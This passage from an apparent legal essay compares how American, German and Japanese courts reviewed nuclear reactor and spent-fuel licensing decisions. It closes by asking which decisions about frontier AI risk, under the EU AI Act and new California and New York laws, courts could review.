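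Bork had feared that a ruling against the NRC would lead to endless licensing proceedings. At Limerick, the NRC published its study in August 1989, six months after the ruling, and reported no significant new information bearing on the licences. The staff then studied such design changes at other plants, according to a later NRC paper to the commissioners. Limerick Ecology Action won only a modest analysis, but the ruling changed how the agency reviewed reactors.

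### Sabotage and terrorism

Limerick Ecology Action lost its challenge over another danger, sabotage. The NRC's staff had said nobody knew how to estimate the probability of sabotage, though they judged that it added no more risk than the uncertainty already in their other estimates. The court accepted this because the group had not produced enough evidence that anyone could do better. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989) reports that one judge dissented, arguing that the NRC may not ignore a risk just because it can't put a number on it.

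The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, quoted that dissent with approval in another case about Diablo Canyon, *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2006). In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, PG&E applied to store spent fuel at the site in up to 140 concrete and steel casks. The Mothers for Peace asked the NRC to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. The NRC gave four reasons for refusing, and the court rejected all of them.

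- The NRC said an attack was too remote a consequence of the licence, citing the 1983 ruling about residents' fear of the Three Mile Island restart. Thomas answered that the 1983 ruling concerned illness caused by the risk of an accident, not the effects of an accident that actually happens. He also found it hard to see how the NRC could call attacks remote while conducting a "top to bottom" review of its defences against them.
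- The NRC said it could not calculate the probability of an attack. Thomas replied that it could study likely weapons, weak points and releases without one. It had required reactor owners to prepare for a hypothetical attack since 1977.
- The NRC said NEPA does not require a "worst-case" analysis. Thomas agreed, but the group had asked for the range of likely effects, not the worst imaginable.
- The NRC said it could not discuss security in public. Thomas accepted that it might have to keep some of the study secret, but not that secrecy excused it from doing one.

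Thomas left the NRC free to decide how to do the study and what to conclude from it.

The Third Circuit disagreed in 2009, when New Jersey challenged the renewal of the Oyster Creek reactor's licence. It applied the 1983 ruling and held that an attack would be the attackers' independent act, too far removed from the NRC's decision for NEPA to cover. It added that the NRC had already considered sabotage and expected its effects to be no worse than those of severe accidents. The Supreme Court had declined to review the Ninth Circuit's decision, so NEPA required the NRC to consider attacks in California but not in New Jersey.

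The Third Circuit's second reason is more convincing than its first. The NRC makes reactor owners pay for guards because it foresees attacks, so it is odd to treat an attack as unconnected with the decision to license a reactor. But the two cases differ, because a new fuel store adds a target and a renewed licence only keeps an existing one. The Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision did not concern terrorism, but it requires courts to defer to agencies on which effects to study, which would help the NRC if the question came up again.

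### What separated the wins from the losses

Whether the NRC had made some finding about the particular danger predicts the outcome of these cases better than whether it had a numerical estimate of the risk. It won on earthquakes without having made the calculation itself, and on sabotage while saying that no calculation was possible. On sabotage there was at least a brief judgment by the staff, and at Oyster Creek there was a comparison with other accidents. The NRC lost at Limerick, where it had relied on a general policy, and in the Diablo Canyon fuel store case, where it had relied on a rule that terrorism never counts. In the cases it lost, it had also spent heavily on studying or preventing the same dangers, which made it hard to tell a court that they were too remote to consider.

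The 1986 earthquake case does not fit this pattern well. The licensing board had refused to consider evidence that was ready to be presented. The NRC still won, because the judges deferred to its reading of its own rule and put the burden of proof on residents who had not been allowed to submit evidence.

An explicit calculation is still better than a bare statement that something is too unlikely, because other people can check it. Bork set out his steps, so Wald could show that he had counted the probability of the accident when he should have assumed the accident would happen. A reader with no training in seismology can follow the dispute, and a judge can check in the same way whether two events are independent. Even a sound probability leaves out how many people an accident would harm, which also became an issue when courts considered fires in spent-fuel pools.

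## What became of the predictions about nuclear waste

Spent fuel is still in pools because nobody has built the repository that was supposed to take it. Utilities designed most of the reactors running in the 1970s to keep used fuel only until it was cool enough to ship for reprocessing or burial. But no American plant had a licence to reprocess commercial fuel. In 1977 President Carter suspended reprocessing for fear that the plutonium would spread, and the pools began to fill up.

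### *Minnesota v. NRC*

Vermont Yankee's pool had room for only 600 fuel assemblies, which would have forced the plant to close in August 1978. Its owner asked the NRC for permission to fit 2,000 there by placing the racks closer together. The owner of the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota wanted to increase capacity from 198 assemblies to 687 in the same way. The NRC's staff studied only the effects of the new racks. Opponents wanted to know what would happen if the fuel never left the pools, since the plants' licences would run out between 2007 and 2009.

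The NRC's appeal board thought the commissioners had already settled the question of waste disposal in 1977, when they turned down a petition from the Natural Resources Defense Council to stop licensing reactors until somebody showed that the waste could be disposed of safely. The commissioners said they had "reasonable confidence" that it could and would be.

In May 1979 the D.C. Circuit sent the cases back to the NRC. Judge Leventhal's opinion, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Minnesota v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), pointed out that the commissioners' confidence was not based on any proceeding devoted to the question. He followed *Vermont Yankee* and did not tell the NRC what procedures to use. He also agreed that it could decide the matter for all reactors at once, because the answer "can never rise above a prediction". But the NRC had to say whether there was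 reasonable assurance of an off-site solution by 2007–09 and, if not, whether the fuel could safely stay at the reactor sites.

Leventhal left the two permissions in force because cancelling them would have shut the plants. The NRDC asked the NRC to stop licensing anyway, and the NRC (1979) refused in a letter to Anthony Roisman.

### The dates

The NRC opened its "waste confidence" proceeding that October and published five findings in August 1984. Four were that burial in a mined repository was technically feasible, that the waste would be managed safely until it was buried, that fuel could stay at reactor sites for at least 30 years after a licence expired, and that extra storage would be available if needed. The other, Finding 2, gave a date for the repository, and the NRC's *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010) describes how that date changed.

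| Year of finding | When the NRC expected a repository | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–09 | Missed |
| 1990 | Within the first quarter of the 21st century | Missed; the period ended in 2025 |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | No date to miss; a court cancelled the finding in 2012 |

Elliott noted in January 2021 that the repository had not been built. In the early 1980s the Department of Energy had allowed at least 14 years between digging its first test shafts and opening a site. On that schedule, a project begun after Elliott wrote could not be taking waste yet.

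The expected date for a repository slipped by 16 to 18 years between 1984 and 1990. The NRC said in 1990 that naming a particular year would "misleadingly imply a degree of precision now unattainable", and it decided to review its findings every ten years instead of every five. A 1999 review left the findings unchanged. A draft of the 2010 update predicted enough repository space within 50 to 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, but the final version replaced that limit with "when necessary". This is close to the NRC's 1977 wording, which the judges in *Minnesota v. NRC* had found too weak to rely on.

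The commissioners had a practical reason to keep expressing confidence that nuclear waste would be disposed of safely. They had said in 1977 that they would not go on licensing reactors without that confidence, so each time a predicted date slipped, they had to find new grounds for it or stop licensing. This doesn't show that they were insincere, but it gives judges a reason to read such forecasts carefully.

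### What failed and what remains untested

These missed dates are separate from the prediction in *Baltimore Gas* that a sealed repository would not leak (the zero-release assumption). That prediction remains untested because no repository has taken spent fuel from American power reactors. Even if one opened tomorrow and stayed dry for fifty years, we would learn little about the next 250,000. The NRC conceded in 1990 that it would probably be impossible to test long-term models of a repository as thoroughly as short-term ones.

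The campaign group Public Citizen pointed to salt water that had leaked into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository that the Department of Energy was developing in New Mexico. It argued that if geologists could not foresee such a leak over a few years, they could hardly forecast events over hundreds of thousands of years. The NRC replied that it had never expected the study of a site to go smoothly. It said that even if Yucca Mountain proved unsuitable, this would cause delay while the government looked for another site but would not reduce confidence in burial itself.

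That is fair, since one bad site does not rule out the others. But it also means almost no single discovery could count against the finding of feasibility, so a court could not check that finding against experience.

The zero in Table S-3 applies only to waste that is in a repository, so the failure to build one still matters. Bazelon accused the Commission of ignoring two dangers, a leak and the lack of any repository, and so far only the second has materialised. In 1983 O'Connor took some comfort from the separate waste confidence proceeding and from Congress's new timetable. The timetable failed, and in that proceeding the NRC did not study what would happen without a repository until a court made it.

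### Technical or political?

By the early 1980s hardly anyone claimed that safe burial was impossible. Even the NRDC told the NRC that "No laws of physics must be violated" to achieve it. People doubted whether the government would manage it. A federal review group had warned in March 1979 that local resistance and similar problems might be harder to solve than the technical ones. In December 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the Department of Energy could technically finish a repository between 1997 and 2006, but called it "futile" to forecast a firm date unless Congress acted.

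Congress passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which persuaded most of the commissioners. In May 1983 they issued draft findings, the NRC's *Rulemaking on the Storage and Disposal of Nuclear Waste*. Two were less sure. John Ahearne, who abstained, wrote that the Act had barely passed, that agencies had often missed congressional deadlines, and that Congress might change its mind at any time. Victor Gilinsky wrote that the uncertainties were so great that "one cannot count on" off-site storage by 2007–09.

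The history of Yucca Mountain largely bears the predictions out. The energy secretary recommended the site in February 2002, Nevada formally objected, and Congress overrode the objection that July. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in June 2008. Opponents submitted 318 contentions, and the NRC's boards admitted all but 17. In early 2010 the new Obama administration proposed a budget that would have ended the project's funding, and in March the department asked to withdraw its application for good. An NRC board refused in June, ruling that the 1982 Act did not allow a withdrawal. Nonetheless, in 2012 the D.C. Circuit described twenty years of work as abandoned and wrote that the country had "not even a prospective site".

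So politics stopped the Yucca Mountain project before the NRC could decide whether the site was safe. Elliott blames mainly local opposition, and Matos, in *Thousands of Half-Lives to Go*, blames "executive and congressional roadblocks". But we can't call the failure purely political, because some 300 objections to the application were never resolved. An earlier site at Lyons, Kansas, had failed because of old boreholes. Political and technical problems also overlap. Metzger notes that burial requires both stable rock and a community willing to live near it, and people who doubt that the rock is stable are unlikely to be willing. Yucca Mountain would not have been enough anyway, since the country may have 150,000 metric tons of spent fuel by 2050, more than twice what the site was meant to hold.

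O'Connor had asked judges to defer to predictions within the Commission's "special expertise". The Commission's engineers know about fuel, metal and rock, but have no special knowledge of how Congress, Nevada and six or seven future presidents will behave. The forecast that failed was mostly about politics, where the argument for deference is weakest.

### *New York v. NRC*

Four states, several environmental groups and the Prairie Island Indian Community, whose homeland is next to the Minnesota plant, challenged the 2010 update. The NRC had dropped the date for a repository and doubled the time for which it considered fuel safe at reactor sites, from 30 years after a plant's licensed life to 60. It had relied on an environmental assessment rather than a full environmental impact statement. Under NEPA, the shorter assessment is enough if the agency properly finds no significant impact.

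In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), Chief Judge Sentelle wrote for a unanimous panel that NEPA applied to the findings because they settled the waste question for every later licence, and nobody could dispute them when a particular plant applied. The NRC had argued that the findings licensed nothing. Sentelle also found three gaps in the assessment.

The first was that the NRC had never considered what would happen if no repository was built. Sentelle wrote that the Commission "apparently has no long-term plan other than hoping" for one. The NRC said it had candidly acknowledged the political obstacles and deserved deference on whether the country would overcome them. Sentelle shared the challengers' "considerable skepticism" but did not need to decide whether judges owe deference to an agency's political predictions. An agency may ignore a harm only if it is "remote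 and speculative", and "reasonable assurance" that a repository will be built is a much weaker claim than that the risk of having none is remote and speculative. The NRC also pointed to Table S-3, but that table presumes a repository.

The second gap concerned leaks from the pools. Several leaks had already contaminated groundwater, and an NRC task force reported in 2006 that some had affected groundwater, or could affect it, as measured against federal drinking-water standards. The NRC answered that the near-term health effects had been negligible, that it was carrying out the task force's recommendations, and that its inspectors would watch for leaks. Sentelle replied that past leaks might have been harmless because of where they happened or through "sheer luck", and that the improvements were untested. He said the promise of inspections amounted to a claim that nothing would leak, for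 what might be close to a century at some plants, because the NRC was "on duty".

The third was about fires, which can start if a pool loses its water and exposes the fuel to air. The NRC had done more work here, studying the probability of a fire under what it considered the most dangerous combinations of conditions and finding it extremely low. But it had not examined the consequences. In their brief in *State of New York v. NRC*, the states said the agency did not deny that a fire's consequences would be catastrophic.

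Sentelle held that the NRC had to put "the weights on both sides of the scale". This is necessary because probability alone does not determine whether a risk is significant. Suppose, for example, that a fire has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in any year. If it would kill ten people, the expected toll is one death every 100,000 years, but if it would kill ten thousand, the expected toll is one death every century. Sentelle added that once the NRC had done the weighing, judges would owe the result considerable deference.

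He accepted that *Baltimore Gas* called for the "most deferential" treatment of the NRC's technical judgments, and he let the NRC keep a single analysis for all plants. But he thought it had not done enough analysis "to merit our deference". On this reading, the passage about the frontiers of science protects an agency's conclusions only after the agency has examined the question.

The court vacated the findings and the rule based on them. According to the NRC's *Waste Confidence*, the commissioners then stopped all licensing activities that relied on the rule and set up a new directorate to develop a replacement.

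### The 2014 rule

In 2014 the NRC adopted the Continued Storage Rule and supported it with a full environmental impact statement, which takes up nearly 1,300 pages of the appendix in the next court case. As before, the rule settles the matter for every reactor, and an opponent can reopen it only by showing that special circumstances justify a waiver.

The states, the Prairie Island community and the environmental groups sued again and lost in the D.C. Circuit, in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). The same judge wrote the opinion. Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the opinion in *Seven County*, was one of the two judges who joined him.

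The NRC had now discussed the chance that there would never be a repository, without putting a number on it, and described the effects. The court thought that was enough, and noted that the challengers had not suggested a way to calculate the chance. The court also accepted that leaks seldom happen and that plants must monitor for them. The NRC had relied on monitoring in 2012 too, but this time it had also analysed what a leak would do.

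The states had a stronger argument about fires. The NRC had taken its figures from two places, a plant at Surry in Virginia, with about 300 people per square mile around it, and one near Lake Michigan, with 860. It admitted that the consequences could be worse at more crowded sites, and that its earthquake data covered only about 70 percent of sites. It answered that the average risk to each individual does not depend on how many people live nearby. That is true, but the total number of people harmed does depend on it, and the NRC had left out that total in 2010. The court conceded that the figures did not cover the worst cases, but deferred to the NRC's view that the risks were "essentially common" to all plants.

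The challengers also attacked three of the NRC's assumptions about the future: that operators would empty the pools within 60 years of a reactor's closing, that somebody would replace the dry storage casks every hundred years, and that institutions would look after the waste forever. The first two have some support. NRC regulations already require operators to empty the pools within 60 years, and pools cost more to run than casks. The NRC also thought casks would probably last longer than a century.

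The third assumption is much harder to accept. The NRC called a loss of institutional control "catastrophic" but "remote", mainly because governments were unlikely to abandon such visible sites. The court found the assumption "both reasonable and necessary", partly because it made the other effects easier to assess. But it is another political forecast, and it covers a far longer period than the one that had just failed. Gilinsky had warned in 1983 that utilities might lose interest in their spent fuel once a site stopped producing power. In 1973 Roisman had asked what the AEC meant by "perpetual management", which the NRC was still relying on forty years later.

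### What the remand changed

The NRC's analysis improved. In 2010 the agency looked 60 years past the end of a reactor's life, assumed a repository would follow, and left out the consequences of a fire. By 2014 it had considered indefinite storage, described those consequences, and discussed ways to reduce the danger, such as moving fuel into dry casks sooner. Some of this would have happened without the court's ruling, because the commissioners had already ordered a study of storage beyond 120 years when they adopted the 2010 update. Sentelle mentioned the study in his ruling.

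In practice the remand changed much less. The new rule imposed no requirements on any reactor, opponents still could not raise the general question in individual hearings, and the fuel stayed where it was. Yet the NRC spent about two years replacing the rule, which delayed the licences that depended on it, and then nearly two more defending the new one in court.

The same challenge would probably fare worse today, because under *Seven County* courts consider whether a better study might have changed the agency's decision. In this case, the NRC did the better study and reached much the same result.

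### What a wrong forecast proves

The two missed dates reflect poorly on the NRC's forecasting, but they are weaker evidence about deference than they may seem. Both concern the same national programme, so they are closer to one failure than to two. The 1984 forecast also had reasonable grounds, because Congress had just passed a statute with a timetable and funding, and the NRC chose a date slightly later than the Department of Energy's target. A reasonable forecast can turn out wrong, and judges review only whether it was reasonable when the agency made it. The 1990 forecast was harder to justify because the first was already slipping. By 2010 the NRC could no longer defend any date, and it stopped giving one.

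The NRC also predicted in 1984 that fuel could stay safely at reactor sites for decades. That prediction, which concerned engineering, a subject the NRC understands, has held up better. Apart from the leaks, none of the litigation depended on harm that stored fuel had already done.

Stricter judges also probably would not have produced a more accurate date. Gilinsky made a better forecast from the same evidence in 1983, but a court could not have known that he, rather than his colleagues, was right. His forecast would not have stopped any licences, because he too thought the fuel could safely stay at the reactors for an extended period.

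Closer review by the courts could have led the NRC to study sooner what would happen if its forecast failed. In 1979, Judge Tamm, agreeing with Leventhal in the Minnesota case, wrote that if no off-site solution was likely in time, the NRC would have to decide whether fuel could stay at the plants "for an indefinite period". The NRC did not publish a full study of indefinite storage until 2014, although it could have done one at any time without knowing when or whether a repository would open.

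## Reactor licences in German and Japanese courts

German and Japanese judges heard the same kinds of dispute as American judges, often in the same years, but did not apply the American test of whether a decision is arbitrary and capricious. In both Germany and Japan, residents can ask a court to cancel a reactor's permit, and judges leave most scientific judgments to the executive. The two countries differ over what happens when officials have not investigated a danger properly.

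### Kalkar and the risk citizens must bear

In December 1972 German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court doubted that such a general rule was enough for a technology that produces and recycles plutonium, and asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether parliament had to set more specific criteria.

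In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. The court reasoned that Parliament had to decide for itself whether the country should use nuclear energy, and had done so. Parliament could leave the details to the executive, because rigid rules would fall behind the science and make people less safe. A statute that refers to "generally recognized technical rules" lets officials follow the view of most practising engineers, who may be slow to accept new findings. The Act's reference to existing scientific knowledge is stricter, because it requires protection to improve as knowledge does.

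The judges also accepted a "residual risk", a possibility of damage that nobody can rule out with absolute certainty. The chance of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still if the consequences would be worse. The authorities may grant a licence only if damage appears practically impossible on current science, a threshold the judges called "practical reason". They attributed any doubt beyond this threshold to the limits of human knowledge and said all citizens have to bear it. The legal scholar Rybski notes that this idea is controversial but that the court has applied it consistently.

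"Practical reason" sets no numerical limit, so a judge can't use it to decide whether one accident in 100,000 years is too many. In practice the executive decides, much as the NRC decides what "adequate protection" means. The judges also left the larger choice to politicians, as Justice Rehnquist had done in *Vermont Yankee* four months earlier. They wrote that "only the future will show" whether breeder reactors would be useful or harmful. But they also required parliament to act again if the feared dangers later became likely, a duty that Rehnquist did not mention.

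The builders finished the plant in the 1980s, but the state government would not let it start, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991.

### Wyhl and Mülheim-Kärlich

*Kalkar* was about the statute, while the Federal Administrative Court, the highest German court for most disputes with public authorities, had to decide how judges should review individual permits. Its leading decision, in December 1985, upheld the permit for a reactor planned at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine. According to IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a legal brief against another German plant, the court held that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes, or the resulting risk estimate, with their own.

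That deference depends on the authority collecting enough data, considering every tenable scientific view instead of only the prevailing one, and making cautious assumptions. The authority may not ignore a possible harm merely because science can neither confirm nor rule out the cause. The D.C. Circuit held nearly the opposite in the 2023 lobster case, where the fisheries service had to disregard a harm it could not predict. The statutes partly explain the difference, since the German Act expressly requires precaution.

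A completed reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, near Koblenz, lost its permit because the authority had not met such conditions. The state had issued the first partial permit in 1975. Because of a geological fault under the planned site, the builders moved the reactor building about 70 metres and changed the plant's layout. In September 1988 the Federal Administrative Court cancelled the permit because the authority had not made the required overall safety assessment for the new arrangement. The reactor had been operating commercially for about a year and never ran again.

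The state issued a new permit in 1990, and residents challenged that too. In January 1998 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that the permit was invalid because the authority had not investigated the earthquake risk enough. The judges did not find that the reactor was unsafe or estimate how strong an earthquake might be. By contrast, the NRC won the Diablo Canyon case after refusing to hear evidence about earthquakes and evacuation. Justice Douglas had warned in 1961 that no agency would want to turn a finished reactor into a white elephant, and at Mülheim-Kärlich it was the judges who did so, over the agency's objections.

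In 1979 the German Constitutional Court had already rejected a neighbour's complaint about the plant, but it held that officials can violate the right to life by disregarding licensing procedures that exist to protect that right. The court gave constitutional weight to procedures that parliament had already enacted, whereas Bazelon had wanted American agencies to go beyond the procedures in the statute.

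German judges later applied the same approach to terrorism. The Federal Administrative Court's *Urteil BVerwG 7 C 39.07* (2008) set aside a lower court's judgment about a spent fuel store at Brunsbüttel, on the Elbe, and sent the case back. In 2013 the lower court cancelled the store's permit because the licensing authority had not properly investigated a deliberate crash by a very large airliner or an attack with modern anti-tank weapons. The fuel stayed there under a government order because there was nowhere else to store it.

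### Ikata: the government goes first

Residents near the Ikata plant, on the island of Shikoku, brought Japan's leading case. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning how to examine and make a determination on a dispute* (1992) rejected their challenge but set out a test that later challengers have used. Judges do not decide for themselves whether the reactor is safe, but they should find the permit illegal if the agency relied on unreasonable safety criteria or on a review containing errors or omissions "that cannot be overlooked".

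In Japan, residents challenging a licence must in principle prove that the agency's decision was unreasonable. But because the agency holds all the documents from the safety review, it must first show, with evidence, that its criteria and its review were sound. If it fails, the judges presume that its decision was unreasonable. The Supreme Court of Japan also held, however, that residents had no constitutional right to take part in the licensing process or see the documents during it.

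Judges assess a permit using the scientific knowledge available when they rule, even if it postdates the agency's decision. The residents could therefore cite the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which happened years after the government approved Ikata. They lost on that point because the lower court had found that the accident did not undermine the safety review.

A third part of the ruling helps the government by limiting a reactor's first permit to its "basic design" and leaving the details to later approvals. The justices excluded solid waste disposal and spent fuel reprocessing from the review for that first permit. Challengers therefore could not contest it over nuclear waste, an issue American courts argued over for decades.

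A court may uphold a reactor permit even when it finds an error in the safety review. In December 2000 a court in Matsuyama found that the government had wrongly assessed an active fault near Ikata's second reactor, according to The Japan Times' *Court faults safety study but won't close reactor* (2000). The court still let the permit stand.

### Monju

In 1983 the Japanese government approved Monju, a prototype fast breeder reactor on the coast of Fukui prefecture. Residents sued in 1985, after the deadline for an ordinary challenge had passed, so they had to argue that the permit had been void from the start. Japanese law normally treats a permit as void only if it has a defect that is both serious and obvious.

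In December 1995, during the case, liquid sodium leaked from the cooling system and caught fire. Sodium reacts with the moisture in concrete and can cause a hydrogen explosion, so the builders had covered the floor with steel plates. Investigators found that leaked sodium corrodes the steel faster than expected, which the safety review had not considered.

A district court still ruled for the government in 2000, because it regarded the plates as a detail rather than part of the basic design. In January 2003 a branch of the Nagoya High Court declared the permit void. According to a scholarly note on the case, known in English as *Isobe v. Prime Minister*, the court no longer required an obvious defect, since the harm from a serious accident would be immeasurable. A serious defect was enough, and one existed if nobody could deny "the concrete possibility" of a radioactive release. The court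 found serious flaws in how the reviewers had dealt with sodium leaks, damaged steam generator tubes and a core meltdown. According to the note, this was the first time a government agency in Japan had lost a suit over a reactor permit.

The Supreme Court restored the permit in May 2005, saying that accidents "could be prevented by designs in subsequent stages", as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Japanese ruling boosts fast breeder technology*. This is reasonable for an ordinary reactor, because engineers have built many and know which parts of the design can be settled later, but it is less convincing for Monju. The high court had pointed out that fast breeders were still experimental, and concluded that the first review should cover more of the design. Fermi 1, another fast breeder, partially melted down because of a late addition to its design, which supports the high court's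 view. Monju had hardly run when the government decided to scrap it in 2016.

### Earthquake estimates at Ohi

After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) and made reactor safety rules stricter. In 2017 the NRA found that two reactors at Ohi, also in Fukui, met the stricter rules. The design assumed a ground acceleration of up to 856 gal, nearly nine-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity.

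The operator, Kansai Electric, used a formula based on the size of the fault to estimate how large an earthquake might be. The residents' group, 原告団 (2020), points out that the formula is an average drawn from 53 sets of data from past earthquakes around the world. Real earthquakes vary around that average. If the variation follows a bell curve, half will be larger than the formula predicts, and about one in six will exceed the prediction by more than one standard deviation. The NRA's own review guide required that this variation be considered.

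In December 2020 the Osaka District Court cancelled the permit because the NRA had never examined whether to add anything to the average. Jiji Press' *大飯原発の設置許可取り消し 規制委判断「不合理」* (2020) reports that the judges found an error or omission too serious to overlook, which is the test from the Ikata case. The cancellation was the first under the rules adopted after Fukushima. The judges did not say how large an earthquake the plant should withstand. The ruling resembles Mülheim-Kärlich in this respect, but its practical effect was very different. World Nuclear News' *Japanese court rejects safety approval of Ohi units* explains that the reactors could keep running until the ruling became final, and the government appealed.

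The NRA deleted the clause about variation from its guide in June 2022. On 28 May 2026 the Osaka High Court reversed the ruling, according to Jiji Press' *規制委の設置許可は妥当＝「不合理認められず」*. The court held that the clause had not required the NRA to consider adding to the average, and that Kansai Electric had allowed for variation by choosing cautious data. It accepted that earthquakes larger than the average needed to be considered, according to 聯合新聞網's *福島核災後首逆轉…大阪高院推翻居民訴求 維持核電廠設置許可*, which relied on Japanese media reports.

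Cautious data can make up for variation. In this formula, an earthquake's size, measured by its seismic moment, grows with the square of the fault's area, so assuming a fault 20 percent larger raises the estimate by 44 percent. Justice O'Connor accepted a similar offset in *Baltimore Gas*, but the argument is stronger at Ohi because the caution and the omission affect the same number. Someone still has to check whether 44 percent covers most of the variation or only a little of it. The district court objected that the NRA had not examined whether to add more to the estimate.

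The high court's evidence about the guide is weaker. The court relied on a written opinion from experts who had helped draft the guide, according to 世界日報's *大飯原発訴訟 専門性重視した適切な判断* (2026), an editorial that welcomed the ruling. An opinion the drafters gave years later doesn't show that the NRA considered the problem in 2017. An American court following *State Farm* would normally look for the reasons the agency gave when it made its decision.

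Residents can also sue the operator to stop a reactor without challenging its permit. The Hiroshima High Court ordered the suspension of the No. 3 reactor at Ikata in 2017 and again in 2020, but both orders were overturned on appeal, according to Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Bid to Halt Western Japan N-Reactor*. In July 2026 the Kyoto District Court rejected a similar suit by some 3,400 people against the Ohi reactors, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Court Nixes Suit Seeking Halt of Oi Nuclear Plant*.

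### How the three systems compare

| | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must justify the decision? | Challengers must show a fault in the agency's reasons or record | The court looks into the facts itself and checks the authority's investigation for gaps | The agency must first show that its decision was reasonable |
| Which science counts? | What the agency had before it when it decided | Generally, what was known when the authority issued the permit | What is known when the court rules |
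| Is an incomplete investigation fatal? | Sometimes, but the court may leave the licence in force while the agency does more work | It can be enough to cancel the permit | Only if the gap is too serious to overlook and concerns the basic design |
| Did licences fall? | No reactor from Fermi 1 to Limerick lost its licence for good in court | Mülheim-Kärlich's did, as did the Brunsbüttel fuel store's | Monju's and Ohi's did, but higher courts restored both |

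Japan's rule that the agency must justify its decision first looks the most favourable to residents, yet they have not won a lasting victory over a reactor permit under it. The rule demands little of the agency if judges accept a general explanation or treat the disputed part as a detail to be settled later.

Japanese residents can challenge a reactor licence in court more easily than American ones. In *高浜原子力発電所１号機及び２号機運転期間延長認可処分等取消請求事件* (2025), the Nagoya District Court allowed anyone living within 170 kilometres of the Takahama reactors to sue. An American neighbour must first persuade the NRC to admit them to the licensing proceeding, as Texas learned in the waste storage case.

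Judging a reactor licence by current science makes sense if the case is meant to decide whether the reactor should keep running. Officials may lose because of something nobody knew when they approved the plant, but they may also benefit if later research confirms a guess they had little basis for. Under the American rule, residents with new evidence have to ask the NRC to reopen the matter, and the Three Mile Island leak tests showed how difficult that can be.

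The number of lost licences is weak evidence of how strict the judges were, because there were few cases and the outcomes depended on which permits residents challenged and how well officials had prepared. But Mülheim-Kärlich shows that judges can leave scientific conclusions to the executive and still cancel a permit for a poor investigation. The judges did so without Bazelon's extra hearings or forming their own view about earthquakes. Adler reads *State Farm* and *Baltimore Gas* together as requiring much the same of American courts, although American judges have more often let the plant run while the agency corrects its work.

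The German approach is open to the objection that Rehnquist made in *Vermont Yankee*, that officials can't know in advance how much they must do to satisfy the judges. The authority at Mülheim-Kärlich had the first judgment to guide its second attempt, and still failed. The litigation ended 23 years after the first permit, and the finished power station had stood idle for almost ten of those years.

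## Decisions about AI risk that courts can review

The German and Japanese cases all began with a permit that a resident could ask a judge to cancel. Americans who fear an AI model have no permit to challenge, because no federal agency licenses the most capable "frontier" models as the NRC licenses reactors. The accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so judges have nothing to review. People also can't easily sue over the lack of regulation, because under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts presume that they may not review an agency's choice not to enforce a law.

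Officials do sometimes act against AI models under more general powers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two models made by the AI company Anthropic, then lifted them 18 days later (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Hendrix (2026) argues in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the episode is further evidence that the United States needs a more stable regulatory system.

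### The European Commission

The European Union has a regulator for AI models, although it has no licensing system either. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act of 2024 against developers of general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

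The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, and it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the danger. It can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that refuses may face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

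The developer has two months to challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, which judges the decision by what was known when the Commission made it. The judges can change the amount of a fine as they see fit, but they defer more on the danger itself, overturning complex technical assessments only for a "manifest error". Since *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, they also check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. This is close to Adler's reading of American law, in which judges examine the investigation closely but leave the conclusion to the agency.

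EU judges also let officials act before the science is settled. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to health. The court held that officials may take precautions without proof, but not against a purely hypothetical risk. It also held that officials who reject their scientific advisers' opinion need scientific reasons of comparable quality. The fisheries service would have had a better chance under this rule in the lobster case it lost in Washington.

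EU courts will rarely hear a challenge from someone who thinks the Commission has been too lenient. Challengers must usually show that a decision concerns them individually unless it is addressed to them, and a danger they share with everyone else is not enough. The powers are so new that no EU court appears to have ruled on their use.

### State laws and a company's own assessment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

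If a developer breaks California's law, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general is an ordinary party who has to prove the case, and the judge does not have to defer to the attorney general's view of the risk. New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act in the same way. If New York's new office makes formal rules or findings, companies could challenge them under Article 78 of the state's civil practice law, which has its own arbitrary-and-capricious test.

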